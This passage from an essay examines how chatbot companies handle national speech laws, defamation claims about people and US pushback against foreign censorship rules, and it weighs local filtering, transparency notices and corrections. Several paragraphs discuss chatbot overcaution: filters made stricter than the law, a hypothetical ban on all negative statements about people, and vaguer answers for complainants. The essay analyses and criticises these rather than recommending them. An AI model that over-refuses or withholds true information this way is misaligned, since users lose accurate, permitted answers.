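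| X restricted sexual images of real people | Two national blocks and European regulators | Partly everywhere, partly where illegal | Likely, but no single cause |
| Google removed Gemma from AI Studio | A US senator's complaint | Everywhere on that website | Political pressure, no court order |

These cases suggest that companies tend to respond globally to false claims about people, but sometimes limit other restrictions to one country. The Turkish posts are the only clear example of a local response to an insult law. No company in the table is known to have given its chatbot a different political opinion for one country. However, the sample favours obvious changes, because outsiders notice an error message or a withdrawn product more easily than a slightly more cautious answer.

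### Should a chatbot follow local rules?

Kolt and colleagues point out that private companies write most of the rules that chatbots follow, often with little public input. If a parliament has decided that people may not publicly insult the president, an American company has no obvious right to overrule it for that country's citizens. Applying the ban only in that country also limits it to the people who can vote on it. A chatbot could refuse to write a satirical poem about the Turkish president for someone in Ankara while still writing it for someone in Chicago and helping the user in Ankara with everything else.

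The democratic argument depends on voters being able to judge their government. A company that hides allegations about officials from voters, as Turkey's smaller orders against Grok mostly required, weakens the democratic process that is supposed to justify the rule. Governments also have the most to gain from controlling answers about themselves, so a company should be more suspicious of a demand to change political answers than of one to correct a date of birth.

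A company's lawyers can make a chatbot's filter stricter than the law parliament passed. They have to turn a vague statute into instructions for the filter, and they have little reason to risk a prosecution so that a user can read a borderline joke. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law applies. If the developer decides alone, local settings give voters less control than the democratic argument suggests.

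Users have a claim to information whether or not a machine has a right to speak. Brown (2026) suggests in the forthcoming *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that users' right to receive information may make some forms of chatbot regulation illegitimate. He also argues that a social network needs to justify making a post very hard to find, just as it needs to justify deleting it. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that leaves a scandal out of its answer about a minister.

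Local settings can also make a chatbot contradict itself, if it gives people in Vienna and Ankara different accounts of the same official. Defenders of local settings can fairly reply that a chatbot doesn't contradict itself by refusing to write a rude poem in one country but not another.

### The trouble with one rule for everyone

A single worldwide standard avoids these contradictions. It may also help a company resist government demands. A company that has no Turkish setting can argue that obeying a demand from the Turkish government would mean changing the chatbot for the whole world. Once it has built one, the government knows that the company can easily add another forbidden subject.

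But this only helps if the worldwide standard is permissive and the company can afford to be blocked. If companies instead applied the strictest rule they faced to everyone, Thailand's ban on insulting its king could limit what an American student can ask about Thai history. People in the United States never voted for the Thai law, so the democratic argument for obeying it doesn't apply to them.

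R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) that foreign rules already shape what Americans read on social networks, because platforms usually have one set of terms worldwide. When the rules come from the EU, this is often called the Brussels effect. The institute cites a House Judiciary Committee report on more than 100 closed-door meetings in which European regulators allegedly pressed companies to adopt global moderation rules. The meetings are evidence of pressure, but they don't show how much content companies removed because of it, since social networks also moderate content to please advertisers and users.

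Defamation law could produce a different kind of overcaution. TCI Law suggests that Google could largely avoid liability by programming its AI never to make a negative statement about any person or company. But the AI then couldn't give a useful answer to someone who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. TCI Law calls such an AI "completely useless", which is a slight exaggeration, but the rule would block true negative statements as well as false ones. For example, a customer about to pay a builder in advance would not learn that the builder was convicted of fraud last year.

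The cost comparison helps explain why Google is unlikely to go that far. Correcting one false claim may cost 0.2, but a ban on all negative statements would cost far more because it would make the chatbot less useful, including in countries where truth is easy to prove. Companies are more likely to settle on vaguer answers about people who complain. People with lawyers would then get more protection than people without them, whether or not the chatbot's statements about them were true.

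### American resistance to foreign speech rules

An American company also has to consider its own government, which treats many foreign speech rules as attacks on American firms. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the EU's former top technology regulator, and four campaigners against disinformation (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). The department relied on a provision that excludes people whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused European "ideologues" of coercing American platforms into punishing American viewpoints. Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025)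 reports immediate rebukes from Paris and Berlin.

David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, rejects Rubio's account in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026). He argues that there is no censorship or viewpoint discrimination, and that European governments were responding to years of online incitement against migrants and minorities. He has a good point about the EU's fine on X over matters such as deceptive checkmarks. His denial is harder to accept if it covers every national law that the Digital Services Act helps to enforce. A ban on Holocaust denial singles out a viewpoint, even though that viewpoint is false and Europe has strong historical reasons for the ban.

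In July 2026, in a challenge brought by a coalition of researchers, federal judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the wider visa policy behind the bans. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* describes the policy as purportedly aimed at fighting censorship. Officials had told consulates to look for visa applicants with experience in fact-checking, content moderation and similar jobs. In a passage quoted in Masnick's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026), Boasberg distinguished this ordinary work from coercion by foreign states, such as threats of arrest and fines. He declined to review individual visa refusals. No later ruling appears to have changed the position by early December 2026.

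Some members of Congress want a more direct defence. On 27 August 2026 Representative Michael Rulli of Ohio introduced the GRANITE Act. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) calls it the first federal bill to shield Americans from foreign censorship. The bill would stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines or orders based on a "foreign censorship law", which it defines partly by conflict with the First Amendment. The SPEECH Act already does something similar for defamation judgments. An American who receives such an order could also sue the foreign state in federal court, but could win only a declaration that the order is unenforceable. Wyoming's version offered at least a million dollars in damages, according to R Street Institute, which prefers the federal approach because it gives people less financial incentive to sue.

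The GRANITE Act would do little for the largest companies. Alexandersson (2026) observes in the Swedish commentary *GRANITE ACT* that most of them have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, which European authorities could still fine. The bill also wouldn't stop a company from changing its worldwide rules to keep its European customers. It could matter more to a small American developer with no assets in Europe. If the bill cut that developer's expected penalty for ignoring a foreign insult rule from 6 to 1, the developer would probably ignore the rule rather than pay 1.1 for a local filter.

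The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Inserra (2026) was still arguing for it in *The GRANITE Act*, on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It does not appear to have passed since then.

Congress would have difficulty banning American companies from voluntarily adopting foreign rules. Mei argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) that current First Amendment doctrine protects AI-generated content and treats moderation as editorial judgment. If she is right, the First Amendment protects a company's choice to apply a German rule in Ohio. Mei also notes that the Trump administration issued an order on restoring free speech, then barred the Associated Press from press events because it would not adopt the government's preferred place names. American opposition to foreign speech rules therefore doesn't reliably predict which chatbot answers the government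 would tolerate at home.

### Middle courses

A company can tell users when a law has made it withhold something, as OpenAI has promised to do. Without an explanation, users may speculate, as they did in the David Mayer episode. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on a single conspiracy forum, where many people suspected a connection with the Rothschild family, a frequent target of antisemitic myths. If a notice said that a Turkish order prevents an answer, the user would also know to look for the information elsewhere. For a defamed businessman, a corrected answer is better than a notice, which may make readers suspect the worst.

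Publishing the orders themselves would let outsiders check whether a company had gone further than the law required. It would also have prevented much of the confusion about whether Turkey had banned Grok or only some of its posts. A related US bill, the JAWBONE Act, would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers and other intermediaries into suppressing lawful speech, and would make official communications about users' speech more transparent (McKinney, 2026, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*). A Senate committee passed it on 16 September 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*).

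The bill would not cover a Turkish judge, but companies could publish foreign orders voluntarily. They would need to remove the names of defamation victims to avoid repeating the accusation. Some countries may forbid publication altogether, in which case a company could at least publish the number of orders it receives.

The most promising way to deal with false claims is to correct them when someone complains. The company doesn't have to predict every error, and users lose nothing if the correction is accurate. But the company must make it possible to complain. Hood's lawyers struggled even to find out which company to write to, and Google sent the Munich publishers from an email address to an online form. The company must also check each complaint, because a businessman who really was convicted of bribery might deny it too. And it should correct the false sentence rather than block the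 person's name, which OpenAI evidently could do in the newer version of ChatGPT.

TCI Law proposes adding a prominent disclaimer at the start of each overview. Google's existing notice comes at the end, in small grey text. A better notice would be easy to add and might persuade a German court that Google should be liable only after a complaint. It would do little for the publishers, because their customers could still read the claim that the publishers were running a scam.

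For insult laws, the best compromise is to adapt the wording to the country but keep the facts the same. The chatbot could decline to call Turkey's president a crude name in Ankara and still report that a court had criticised him, or that journalists doubted an official's diploma. Voters would still get most of the information they need, and the company would have to judge only whether a phrase is abusive. A chatbot that gives accurate answers about the gas chambers everywhere complies with French law on Holocaust denial without a separate setting for France.

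The compromise fails where a state punishes true statements, as Thailand can under its royal insult law, or suppresses allegations, as Turkish courts have done. A company that gives the same facts everywhere would then have to refuse the question openly, accept the penalty or leave the country. An open refusal is the least bad option for most users, since it keeps the rest of the chatbot available and doesn't present the government's version as the truth.
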